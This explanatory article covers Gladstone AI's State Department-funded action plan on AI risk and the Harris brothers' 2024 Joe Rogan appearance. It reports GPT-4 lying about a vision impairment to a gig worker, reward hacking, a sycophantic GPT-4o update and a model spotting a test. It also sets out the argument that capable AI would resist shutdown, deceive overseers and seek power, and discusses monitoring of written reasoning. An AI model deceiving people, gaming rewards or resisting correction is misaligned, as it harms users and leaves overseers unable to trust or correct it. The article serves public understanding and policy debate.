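# Gladstone AI on The Joe Rogan Experience and its State Department-commissioned report on AI risk

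## Gladstone AI, the State Department contract and the invitation to Rogan's show

Gladstone AI is a small American company that briefs and trains government officials on artificial intelligence. Its founders include the brothers Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, and Edouard Harris, its chief technology officer. In February 2024 the brothers and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, delivered an action plan, *Defense in Depth*, to the US State Department. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argued that advanced AI was creating dangers on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and that the government should license the companies building it, cap the computing power they use and restrict the release of their strongest models. Three months later the brothers spent almost two and a half hours explaining their worries on The Joe Rogan Experience, the podcast with the largest audience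 in the United States.

They returned to the show in April 2025, after writing a second report, separate from the action plan and mainly about Chinese espionage. China took up only part of the 2024 conversation.

When the press introduced the brothers in 2024, it repeatedly mentioned that they had run an AI company and that the State Department had paid for their work. Both are true, though the State Department's funding is a weaker credential than it sounds.

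### From a startup to government briefings

The Harris brothers trained as physicists. They founded several AI startups, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, and one of these went through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, was running Y Combinator at the time. In TIME's story on the action plan, *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers cite this history as evidence that they wish the industry well. Jeremie told the magazine that they had grown up on the motto "move fast and break things" and still loved it, except where the possible damage is too great. Their background makes it hard to dismiss them as people who dislike technology, though it has no bearing on whether their forecasts are right.

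A language model changed their minds. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text and store what they have learned in a very long list of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, but the design was much the same. OpenAI had mostly made the model bigger and trained it on more text with far more computing power, and GPT-3 could handle tasks that GPT-2 did badly or not at all. Researchers use the term "scaling" for making models more capable by adding computing power and data, without inventing a new kind of machine.

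Jeremie told VentureBeat that GPT-2 had given the brothers some doubts and that GPT-3 made them serious, because it supplied a "slope" and a "y-intercept". These terms describe a straight line on a graph. The intercept is where AI stood in 2020, and the slope is how much it improved with each increase in computing power. With both, one can estimate what a company would get for ten or a hundred times the spending. The method is rough, because a couple of models don't fix a line very firmly, and a line for general ability doesn't show which particular skills will appear or when, which is what a security official would most want to know. It was still a good bet in 2020 on the direction of the field.

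The brothers checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other companies, then left their own company. In *Avoiding extinction*, a GZERO interview from March 2024, Jeremie said the company dated from 2016 and that another firm had since acquired it. The brothers spent the year after they left doing technical AI safety research and briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. About a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they were teaching courses on language models to senior US officials.

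According to TIME, the brothers began briefing American officials in 2021. They told the magazine, rather believably, that officials tended to agree the risk was serious but said it belonged to another team or department. Late that year the brothers found an office that would take it on, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams work across the government on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

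The choice of a nonproliferation office probably mattered, since an agency for commerce or labour might have asked the same two people quite different questions. A nonproliferation office deals with dangerous things that spread, and Harris and colleagues wrote their action plan in its language. They describe risks as "WMD-like" (WMD for weapons of mass destruction), ask for export controls, and measure safety by a "breakout timeline", nuclear analysts' term for the time a state would need to produce the material for a bomb. In the action plan, it means the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the current best.

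GZERO dates the company's founding to 2021 and VentureBeat to 2022. *Gladstone.Ai*, a profile on HigherGov, a site that collects federal contracting records, gives the date as 23 August 2022 and lists the company as a for-profit corporation registered in Delaware with headquarters in Alexandria, Virginia. The first briefings therefore came before the company legally existed, and 2021 is presumably the year the work began. Beall, the third founder, was its first chief executive.

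### The tender and the award

Two months after the incorporation, on 26 October 2022, the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund opened a competition for a study of AI. The fund normally pays for projects that help stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) preserves the call, which was for a comprehensive assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, above all while companies are still developing it. Applicants had to address accidents as well as deliberate harm. Among the accidents, the fund listed misalignment, then a specialists' term, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers intended. The fund offered $250,000 and expected to make one award.

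Applications closed on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bureau was not responding to the excitement over chatbots. Gladstone emphasizes this timing in the announcement quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, which says the department commissioned the work in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. TIME and GZERO both say November. The dates differ depending on whether one counts from the opening of the competition or its close. The work itself must have started later, in January 2023, since the authors describe thirteen months of it, counting back from February 2024.

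According to TIME, the bureau put out the tender after briefings from Jeremie Harris and Beall. Gladstone had helped persuade the bureau that it needed such a study and then won the competition to write it. This needn't be improper. Small firms often have to interest a government in a problem before anyone will pay them to work on it, and nonprofits, universities and other companies in the United States were all free to apply. But the people who later wrote the action plan had raised the alarm with the State Department before it commissioned the study, while a reader of the headlines could easily infer that the department had looked into AI on its own initiative and come away alarmed.

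The three authors drew on conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies and research groups. They delivered the report on 26 February 2024, and Gladstone published it on 11 March. By then Beall had left the company to start a political action committee on AI. TIME, which obtained a copy before publication, gives the length as 247 pages, while other accounts give about 280.

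### What "commissioned" means

The award was legally a cooperative agreement, which is similar to a grant, though news stories called it a contract and that word is adequate for most purposes. Under a cooperative agreement, the government supports work that serves a public purpose and stays involved while the recipient carries it out, whereas under an ordinary contract it buys something for its own use. Neither arrangement commits the government to agreeing with the resulting work.

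Harris and colleagues state on their first page that they produced the document for the State Department to review, that they alone are responsible for its contents, and that their views are not those of the department or the US government. Such disclaimers are routine in government-funded research, and this one shouldn't be read as a rebuke. It does mean that the brothers were speaking for themselves, not for the government, when they called for licences and limits.

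The State Department did not reply to several requests for comment from TIME. An official confirmed to CNN, in a story carried by the Colorado station KRDO, that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. The phrase "State Department-commissioned" therefore means only that one bureau paid a modest sum for an outside assessment.

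According to TIME, the bureau meant the study to inform a decision on whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. TIME asked what had come of that decision and got no answer.

One indirect sign is that on 1 April 2024, three weeks after the action plan came out, the same fund opened another AI competition offering $2 million, eight times the earlier sum. HigherGov's listing of *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024) gives the date, and the U.S. Department of State's notice of the same title (2024) gives the terms. The fund wanted specialists to find ways for AI developers to protect their systems and research against theft and leaks, then test the measures at a developer outside the United States. It cited the chance that AI systems or expertise might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

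So the fund still regarded AI as part of its business in the spring of 2024. There is much less reason to credit the action plan with this. The new call came only five weeks after the plan was delivered, and government offices seldom prepare a funding competition that quickly. The new money was also for locks and procedures at AI companies, which are quite different from a licensing regime or a legal limit on computing power.

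### Weaponization, loss of control and AGI

Harris and colleagues worry about the companies they call frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI and do research that aims at, or could plausibly lead to, artificial general intelligence (AGI). They give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. AGI has no agreed definition. Harris and colleagues define it as a system that outperforms humans in every economically or strategically important domain, including making long-term plans that would work in the real world. TIME, in its story on the same document, used the term for a system that could do most tasks at least as well as a person. Forecasts of AGI within five years, which were common in 2024, are much bolder under the first definition than under the second.

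The report divides the dangers into weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as designing biological or chemical attacks, running disinformation campaigns, controlling swarms of robots, or finding "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security holes that nobody has yet repaired. Loss of control, which needs no malicious user, happens when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. As VentureBeat summarised the reasoning, a very capable system will look for effective ways to reach whatever goal it has ended up with, and gaining power is an effective way to reach most goals. Such a system might prevent people from switching it off, or deceive them.

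Different kinds of evidence bear on these two dangers. Anyone can examine weaponization by looking at what existing models help people do. In March 2024, VentureBeat judged that no system could yet carry out such attacks in full, although there were early signs. Loss of control, in the form the authors feared most, was a prediction about machines nobody had built. The action plan connects the two dangers through theft. A thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded company has the model without any controls the company had placed around it, and each further copy increases the number of people who might misuse the model or lose control of it.

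Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks in a footnote as events "up to and including" human extinction. Most of the headlines were about extinction, but much of what the report proposes would make sense to someone who worried only about the lower end of that range, such as a very destructive cyberattack.

### Rogan's audience and the date of the episode

In March 2024 the brothers told VentureBeat that they next planned to focus on briefing more policymakers in Congress and the executive branch. Jeremie said this had become harder since ChatGPT's release. Before then, he said, almost any policymaker would take the researchers' warnings seriously if they were explained clearly. Opinion had since polarized, with large technology companies lobbying for light regulation and other people demanding a complete stop, which he thought unrealistic. This may help explain why a company that made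 its living briefing officials accepted an invitation to speak to several million podcast listeners.

Joe Rogan is a comedian and mixed martial arts commentator who records long, loosely structured interviews with all sorts of guests. Spotify had carried his show exclusively since 2020, and they signed a new deal in February 2024. The Wall Street Journal put its value at up to $250 million, as Fortune (2024) reported.

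Edison Research's *The Top 50 Podcasts in the U.S. for Q2 2024* (2024) ranked the show first in the country by reach among weekly podcast listeners aged 13 and over for the quarter in which the brothers appeared. The show had 14.5 million followers on Spotify in March 2024, according to The Daily Beast's *Spotify Reveals the True Size of Joe Rogan’s Audience*, and Newsweek counted 16.4 million subscribers on YouTube. These figures can't be added together, because many people will be in both groups, and they don't show how many people heard any given conversation. Spotify cautioned in a comment to Tubefilter (2024) that followers represent neither a show's total audience nor the performance of an episode. The brothers had access to an audience in the millions, but it is not known how many of them listened.

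Rogan's listeners were an unusual audience for a document about export controls. *Joe Rogan dominates Spotify's 2024 podcast rankings*, by the market research company EMARKETER, describes them as 80% male, with 56% between 18 and 34. Of the listeners, 35% were independents, 32% Republicans and 27% Democrats, but in a poll from late October 2024 weekly listeners preferred Donald Trump to Kamala Harris by 54% to 26%.

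The 2024 episode is number 2156. *The Joe Rogan Experience* (2024), a listing in the podcast directory Metacast, dates it to 25 May 2024, just under eleven weeks after the action plan came out, and gives its length as two hours and 27 minutes. The numbered episodes on either side were with the comedians Brian Redban and Duncan Trussell. The show's official description calls Gladstone an organization "dedicated to promoting the responsible development and adoption of AI" and does not mention the State Department.

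## The case the brothers made to Rogan in May 2024

The conversation with Rogan also covered weapons, espionage and uneasy employees at the labs, but the brothers' central argument was roughly as follows. AI becomes more capable as companies spend more on it. Nobody knows how to reliably give such a system a chosen goal, and a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to resist correction. Competition leaves the companies too little money and time to solve this, so the government has to set a binding minimum safety standard for all of them.

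The brothers relied heavily on stories about AI systems behaving oddly as evidence. The original sources support most of these stories, though the brothers got details wrong. Those sources should change what a listener concludes from two of the stories: GPT-4's lie to a gig worker and the chatbot that seemed to complain of suffering.

### Capability and spending

The brothers' argument starts from the trend that had alarmed them in 2020. If it continues, a company with enough money can build a more capable system before anyone, including its own staff, understands how it works.

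METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now provides a better trend line than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It measures models by the length of the software tasks they can finish, counted in the time a human programmer would need. According to figures published in the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model in the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, twice the figure for a model two months older. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the length doubled about every five months.

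So the brothers were right about the direction, and their forecast has held up better than most from 2024. But the chart behind these figures plots ability against time, not spending. OpenAI's o1 was the company's first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in writing before it answers, so some of the gain came from new methods as well as bigger budgets. The cause of the gain hardly affects the danger the brothers described, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to contain that danger by limiting computing power.

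### Goals that nobody chose

The brothers next claimed that the developer of a modern AI system chooses how to score its behaviour rather than writing a goal into it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights towards whatever behaviour scores well. Several different goals may produce the same high-scoring behaviour, in which case the developer can't tell from the score which one the system has learned.

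To illustrate this, the brothers described a game character that had learned to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the character ran to where it used to be. The brothers spoke of Mario, but the game was CoinRun, a platform game researchers use to test how well trained agents handle unfamiliar levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that started each level on the left and earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies quite skilfully.

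Apart from the name of the game, the story is accurate. The researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent learned to go right instead, because that had always led to the reward in training. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers chose the intended objective, R, and the one the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective, R′. They use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but pursues R′.

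A low score alone doesn't prove this, since a broken agent also scores badly. Their formal definition therefore also compares two explanations of the agent's path τ, one in which the agent pursues some reward and one in which it is a device with no goal. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if, on average over the test levels, the path is more probable under the first explanation, or p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

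The result has held up. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated it. In another rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but this doesn't refute the result, because a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. An agent that runs to the right will bump into a lot of coins. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The same papers also describe fixes. In the original experiment, agents did far better once the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In the 2022 replication, an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any further reward, and turned back for coins that the standard agent missed. These results count against any suggestion that training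 must produce the wrong goal.

But each fix involved showing the agent some levels in which the coin had moved, so someone had to know or find out that the coin's position was confusing it. A system meant to run a company or a laboratory could be confused in many more ways, and its developers might learn of one only after the system had acted on it. The coin experiments support the brothers' claim that nobody can *reliably* put a chosen goal into a system.

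In the example of the simulated robot hand, unlike the coin game, the score itself was wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for training a system on goals that are hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system and picks the better one. A program estimates what the person wants from many such choices, and the system trains on that estimate. With about 900 human judgements, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators approved, so the training reinforced this behaviour.

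The brothers' account was right in substance, but the cube-stacking task they described does not appear in OpenAI's post, and the figure of 900 judgements comes from the backflip task. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. That was easy enough with a toy hand, but a similar fix would be harder if the system were writing legal advice or a million lines of code, because the evaluators may not know what would help them judge the work.

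The same fault appeared much more publicly at OpenAI a year after the episode. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then underlying ChatGPT. The new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and OpenAI withdrew it four days later. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's description of the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company presumably didn't intend this. People's approval is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is good, just as the view from one camera was an imperfect measure of a grasp.

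Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. METR reported seeing it in leading commercial models in June 2025, so the problem did not disappear as models became more capable. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found in *School of Reward Hacks* that models trained to game harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. This finding supports the brothers' case better than either of the stories they told, because it suggests that developers can't safely treat small cheats as isolated faults.

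### Why most goals would favour staying on

A game character that runs past a coin is harmless, but the brothers argued that a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe. Their argument predates language models and doesn't depend on what the wrong goal is.

Suppose a future system can make long plans that work in the real world, and has ended up with a goal its makers did not intend. The goal might be dull, such as making a number in a database as large as possible. If someone switches the system off, nobody else will work on increasing the number, and it will probably end up smaller. So the system has a reason to stay on, whatever the number stands for.

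It also has a reason to protect the goal itself. If engineers retrain the system to pursue a different goal, it will work toward that one instead, which is a loss by the standard of the old goal. A good planner would also seek power in the form of money, computing time, access to other machines and influence over people, because these are useful for nearly any purpose. And if the engineers would correct a system that openly pursued the wrong goal, the system does better by behaving as they wish until they can no longer correct it. None of these steps requires malice, consciousness or an animal-like fear of death.

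A little algebra helps show where the argument is strong and where it is open to attack. Let p be the chance that the system's goal is achieved if the system keeps running, and q the chance if people switch it off. Let s be the chance that an attempt to resist would succeed, and c the amount by which the attempt itself would reduce the chance of achieving the goal. Resistance then makes the goal more likely when s(p − q) > c. For most goals, p is larger than q. For a weak system, s is tiny, so it cooperates. But s grows with capability, so the good behaviour of weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones.

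A critic can also dispute the other terms. If developers could give a system a goal that included accepting correction, p − q would fall to zero or below. A system with a small task and a near deadline has little to gain from staying on afterwards. Close monitoring raises c. A critic can also question the starting assumption, since a system might be extremely capable at many tasks without having a single, stable goal that it plans for across all of them. This last objection is probably the most serious, because the argument describes what an ideal planner would do, and only experiments can show how closely a trained network resembles one.

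Langosco and colleagues are more cautious than the brothers. Citing earlier theoretical work, they say that systems which competently pursue the wrong goal "may tend to seek power" and to deceive their operators. One of their lesser-known experiments comes closer to this than the coin experiment does. An agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training, keys were scarce. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had come to pursue a resource for its own sake, but out of a habit that had been rewarded in training, whereas the system in the brothers' argument would reason its way to doing so.

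### The lie to the CAPTCHA worker

The brothers' best example of a system that deceived someone to get what it needed was GPT-4. As they told it, GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 said that it had a vision impairment. The worker apologised and solved the puzzle.

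ARC Evals, which ran the test and later renamed itself METR, published its log after the story drew more attention than it expected. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers told the model to hire a human through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and gave it an account, a payment card and a false name. The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and described the screen in text. The worker asked whose email address he should use, then set up an account for the model on a CAPTCHA-solving service. When the model met another CAPTCHA as it tried to log in, it proposed handing the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would not have worked. The researcher then deleted the model's reasoning and wrote in a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

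The model came up with the lie itself, later in the exchange. The worker had solved one puzzle and the site had produced another when he asked, with a laughing reaction, whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told him it had a vision impairment. The worker sent the answer without apologising, and the model gave him five stars and a 10% tip. The puzzle had timed out by the time the model returned to the login page, so the operation failed.

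Nobody told GPT-4 to lie to the worker, and it lied because the truth would have got in the way of its task, so the story still illustrates the brothers' reasoning about deception. But this was one run, and the testers had supplied the false identity. ARC Evals says that it let people help the model over small obstacles in order to explore abilities just out of reach. The story could have misled listeners into thinking that GPT-4 could hire and manipulate people unaided in 2023, though it perhaps gave them a fair idea of what the model would do if it could.

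### The model that noticed a test

The brothers told Rogan about a model that could tell when people were watching it, which matters a great deal if a system might behave well only while it is watched. They called the model Claude 2 and said the testers had hidden a sentence about Burger King in a long text. The model was actually Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and the sentence was about pizza.

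The test measures memory. Testers hide one sentence in a mass of unrelated documents and ask a question that only that sentence can answer. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* reports that Opus found the sentence 99.4% of the time, against 94.5% for the older Claude 2.1. Opus sometimes also remarked on the test. It found a line that named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the best pizza topping, and added that the line didn't belong among documents about programming and startups and that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

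Alex Albert, an Anthropic engineer, described this in a post that VentureBeat reprinted, and concluded only that the industry needed more realistic tests. VentureBeat cautioned that Opus could have read about such tests in its training data and recognised the pattern without being self-aware. That is a fair reply to people who took the response as a sign of self-awareness, but it does less to answer the brothers' worry, because a system that only recognises the pattern of a test could still behave differently during one. Opus did not do that here, since it answered the question and said it suspected a test.

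The real problem would be a model that notices tests and doesn't say so. The most encouraging evidence comes from METR (2025), which gave newer models clues and checked whether the reasoning they wrote before answering showed that they had used the clues. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. Monitors were also more reliable when the reasoning was more complex. The experiment tested the use of clues, though, and a model may not need to write down a thought as simple as suspecting a test. Still, GPT-4 wrote down that it was going to make up an excuse, and a long, elaborate deception of the sort the brothers feared ought to be easier to catch than a quick one, at least for as long as models do their hard thinking in readable text.

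### The outputs that looked like suffering

The brothers said that a chatbot made to repeat one word, such as "company", over and over may after a while stop and start talking about itself and its suffering.

Chatbots did break off when asked to repeat a word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) studied the effect in gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and found that "company" was an especially effective word. The text that followed was often nonsense, but a small part of it came word for word from the model's training data, including private contact details, paragraphs from novels and computer code. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 such passages for $200. They suspect that long repetition acts rather like the marker that separates documents in training, so the model stops behaving like an assistant and produces text as if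 starting a new document.

If they are right, a model can produce a lament about suffering without suffering. People have written a great deal about misery, including stories about miserable machines, and a model that falls back on imitating its training data will sometimes imitate that writing. It will imitate other writing too. *Keyword Attacks Break ChatGPT*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, describes rambling and often offensive or religious text from the same generation of model. Nobody took the religious passages as evidence that the model held religious beliefs. The post is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with a model that has stopped responding coherently.

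This doesn't settle whether an AI system could suffer. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which models came to prefer inputs that the researchers called euphoric. When promised more of them, the models grew more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The researchers cautioned that training might have produced the apparent well-being, since developers reward models for emotionally appropriate answers. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in August 2025, a researcher who assesses the welfare of AI models called the position "fundamentally very uncertain". The brothers' main argument doesn't depend on AI being able to suffer, because a system can pursue a goal and resist people who interfere with it without feeling anything.

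### Competition and the case for a floor

The brothers argued that even companies that understood these problems could not risk slowing down on their own to fix them.

Two companies might both accept the argument so far and want to spend an extra six months on safety before training their next models. If only one does, it falls six months behind its rival and loses customers and investors, and the rival still builds its less careful system. Safety work also takes chips and researchers away from the next product. So both companies cut it, though both would have preferred that neither did. A government can change this by imposing the same minimum on everyone, so that a company no longer falls behind by being careful. Governments have long used this reasoning to justify safety rules in industries where customers can't see the danger.

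The strength of the competition argument depends on how much a company really loses by being careful. Customers do punish some faults, and OpenAI took only four days to withdraw the update that made its model flatter users. But users could see that fault. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise would draw no complaints before then, so the market would give its makers little reason to look for the problem. The argument is therefore strongest for the kind of failure the brothers feared most, and rather weak for ordinary defects.

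The remedy has two difficulties. First, a national rule does not bind companies abroad, and the brothers took seriously both rival states and the risk that those states would steal American models. Second, by the brothers' own premises, nobody can reliably tell what goal a system has learned, so a government inspector can't either, and a model that recognises tests makes the inspector's job even harder. A minimum standard would then have to govern things an inspector can measure, such as a lab's locks or the amount of computing power it uses. This partly explains why people who hold this view so often propose limits on size.

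### What they conceded, and a bet on the Riemann hypothesis

The brothers told Rogan that they might be wrong about these dangers and that advanced AI might turn out to be easier to control than they feared. Their case was closer to an argument for insurance, in which a moderate chance of an enormous loss justifies some sacrifice now. But they also conceded that the benefits of AI are large, and every year of delay would mean losing some of them. Nobody can judge how much delay is justified without some estimate of the odds, which the brothers' stories could not provide.

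To show how large the benefits might be, the brothers said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, had bet that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that was then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In May 2024 this would have struck many listeners as a boast, since the chatbots they knew still made mistakes in school arithmetic. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

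The proof is strong evidence for the brothers' belief that AI capability would keep climbing. It is much weaker evidence about control, because AI systems are unusually easy to train in mathematics. A proof is either valid or invalid, and a reader can check it line by line without considering what the system that wrote it was trying to achieve, but nobody yet has a comparable way to check a system's goals.

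## The action plan: licences, limits on computing power and new agencies

Harris and colleagues proposed regulating AI systems by computing power, because an inspector may not be able to tell what goal a system has learned. Under their action plan, companies would have needed permission to train powerful models, and the law would have banned training the most powerful ones until there was better evidence of safety. To support these two rules, the plan called for new offices, research funding, criminal penalties and a treaty.

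Critics attacked the ban's example limits on computing power because, on the usual estimates, they would have outlawed GPT-4, a model already on sale. Edouard Harris replied, correctly, that the numbers were only examples. But any fixed limit becomes less effective over time, because developers need much less computing power each year to reach the same level of ability. A limit that kept people from building a model as capable as GPT-4 in 2023 would have stopped doing so within about three years.

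### Five lines of effort

*Defense in Depth* sets out five "lines of effort", a term from military planning. Executive action comes first, then laws, then treaties, with training and research alongside. The title refers to layering several imperfect barriers so that no single failure is fatal.

In the first one to three years, the administration would act without waiting for Congress. It would create an AI Observatory to follow the field and keep officials informed, impose interim safeguards on AI companies, and set up a task force from several agencies to run those safeguards. It would also tighten controls on the AI supply chain, which includes chips, cloud computing and the models themselves. The authors feared that a law passed at the usual speed would be out of date by the time it took effect.

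The weak point in this first stage is legal authority. The authors list four existing laws that might let the government impose safeguards on private companies, including the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that allows the president to direct industry for national defence. They accept that these laws might not apply. In that case, they would ask the labs to adopt the safeguards voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that competition keeps companies from being careful on their own.

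The second line of effort would prepare the government for an AI emergency. Officials would take courses, agree on a list of warning signs and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. These measures are inexpensive and hard to object to. TIME pointed out that Gladstone is in the business of providing such training, but officials who had never heard of a language model in 2022 presumably did need it.

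The third would pay for research on making advanced AI safe and for developing technical standards. The authors had little faith in testing finished models for dangerous abilities, the main tool then available. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* reports their warning that a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model superficially so that it passes. That is one reason the plan relies so heavily on computing power, which a company can't manipulate in the same way.

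The fourth line of effort contains the licensing agency and the legal penalties, both of which would require legislation from Congress. They are meant to provide safety over the long term, which the report defines as four years and beyond.

The fifth part of the plan would extend the same rules abroad. The United States would build agreement on the dangers, write safeguards into international law, and help found an International AI Agency to check that countries complied. A separate group of allies would control the supply of chips and the machines that make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) similarly proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

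The nuclear comparison is useful because inspectors can find enrichment plants, which are large and use rare equipment, and in 2024 the same was true of the data centres that trained leading models. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that monitoring built into the chips could help verify a treaty. TIME reports that Gladstone wanted the government to explore requiring such monitoring for chip export licences, so that officials could detect a large training run anywhere.

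The plan gives little detail on how to bring China in. Joining would require China to accept limits on a technology it considers vital. If it stayed out, the allies would have to restrict its chip supply enough to make its refusal harmless, and the lower they set their own limits, the fewer chips China would need to overtake them. A treaty that sets very low limits on computing power is therefore harder to reach and does more damage if it fails.

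### The Frontier AI Systems Administration

The proposed licensing agency is called the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA). It would write the safety rules, decide which models they apply to, and grant or refuse permission to train and release models near the frontier. Licences would set conditions on how companies train, monitor and protect their models.

FAISA's most unusual power would be to ban training runs above a chosen size. According to TIME, the authors thought this might calm the race between developers and slow the chip industry's push for faster hardware. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety built up, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. At the time, the US government used computing power only to decide who had to report to it. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government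 was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a ban without an outside shock.

The agency would also have emergency powers. If a model seemed about to cause serious harm, FAISA could suspend a licence, order a company to switch off certain abilities or take extra precautions, and in an extreme case halt AI development generally. A company could later sue for its economic losses if the order proved unjustified. This matters because an official who fears being blamed for a disaster has a strong incentive to use these powers early, and the prospect of paying damages gives the government some reason not to.

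Under the plan, developers would owe a duty of care, so people harmed by an AI system could sue a company that had failed to guard its weights, prevent misuse or stop the system from breaking into other people's computers. The report also proposed criminal penalties for the worst conduct, such as ignoring an order to stop. A developer below the strict licensing level could volunteer for the stricter rules in return for protection from some of this liability. A company that thought its model was harmless could decline and forgo that protection. By seeing which companies volunteered, the government would learn something about how dangerous they thought their models were.

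Two of the proposed restrictions concern publication. Under one, authorities would "urgently" consider making it illegal to release the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison for violators. Edouard Harris said in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* that open models benefit safety research, but that the risks come to outweigh the benefits as models grow more powerful, because anyone can cheaply retrain a released model for a harmful purpose and nobody can recall it. Requiring licensed companies to protect their weights from theft would make little sense if they could post those weights online.

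The authors also suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient. Their examples of important work done outside the big labs included FlashAttention, a way to run a central step of a language model while moving less data inside the chip. Researchers shared it freely, and it spread through the industry. A rule against publishing such work would apply even to university departments that have never trained a large model. The authors conceded that the rule might harm American AI and be unworkable, but without one, their limits on computing power would steadily become less effective.

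### The tiers and the models in them

To show how licensing might work, the full plan sorts models into four tiers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computing.

Companies often don't publish this total, but outsiders can estimate it. For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is much larger overall but uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so its total is about half that of Llama 3 70B. The figure for GPT-4 is less certain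 because OpenAI has kept the details secret.

| Tier | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment in the example | Models, with estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 | Largely left alone | GPT-2 |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 | Lighter duties, including an ability test | GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | Strict safeguards, especially for the weights | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), Llama 3 70B (6 × 10^24) |
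| 4 | 10^25 and above | Training barred | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |

Meta released Llama 3 70B for anyone to download in April 2024, five weeks after Gladstone published the plan, and DeepSeek did the same with V3 that December. Both models belong to tier 3, where Gladstone says a leak of the weights would be irreversible and could endanger national security. GPT-3, which by then was four years old and no longer impressed many people, would have been in tier 2.

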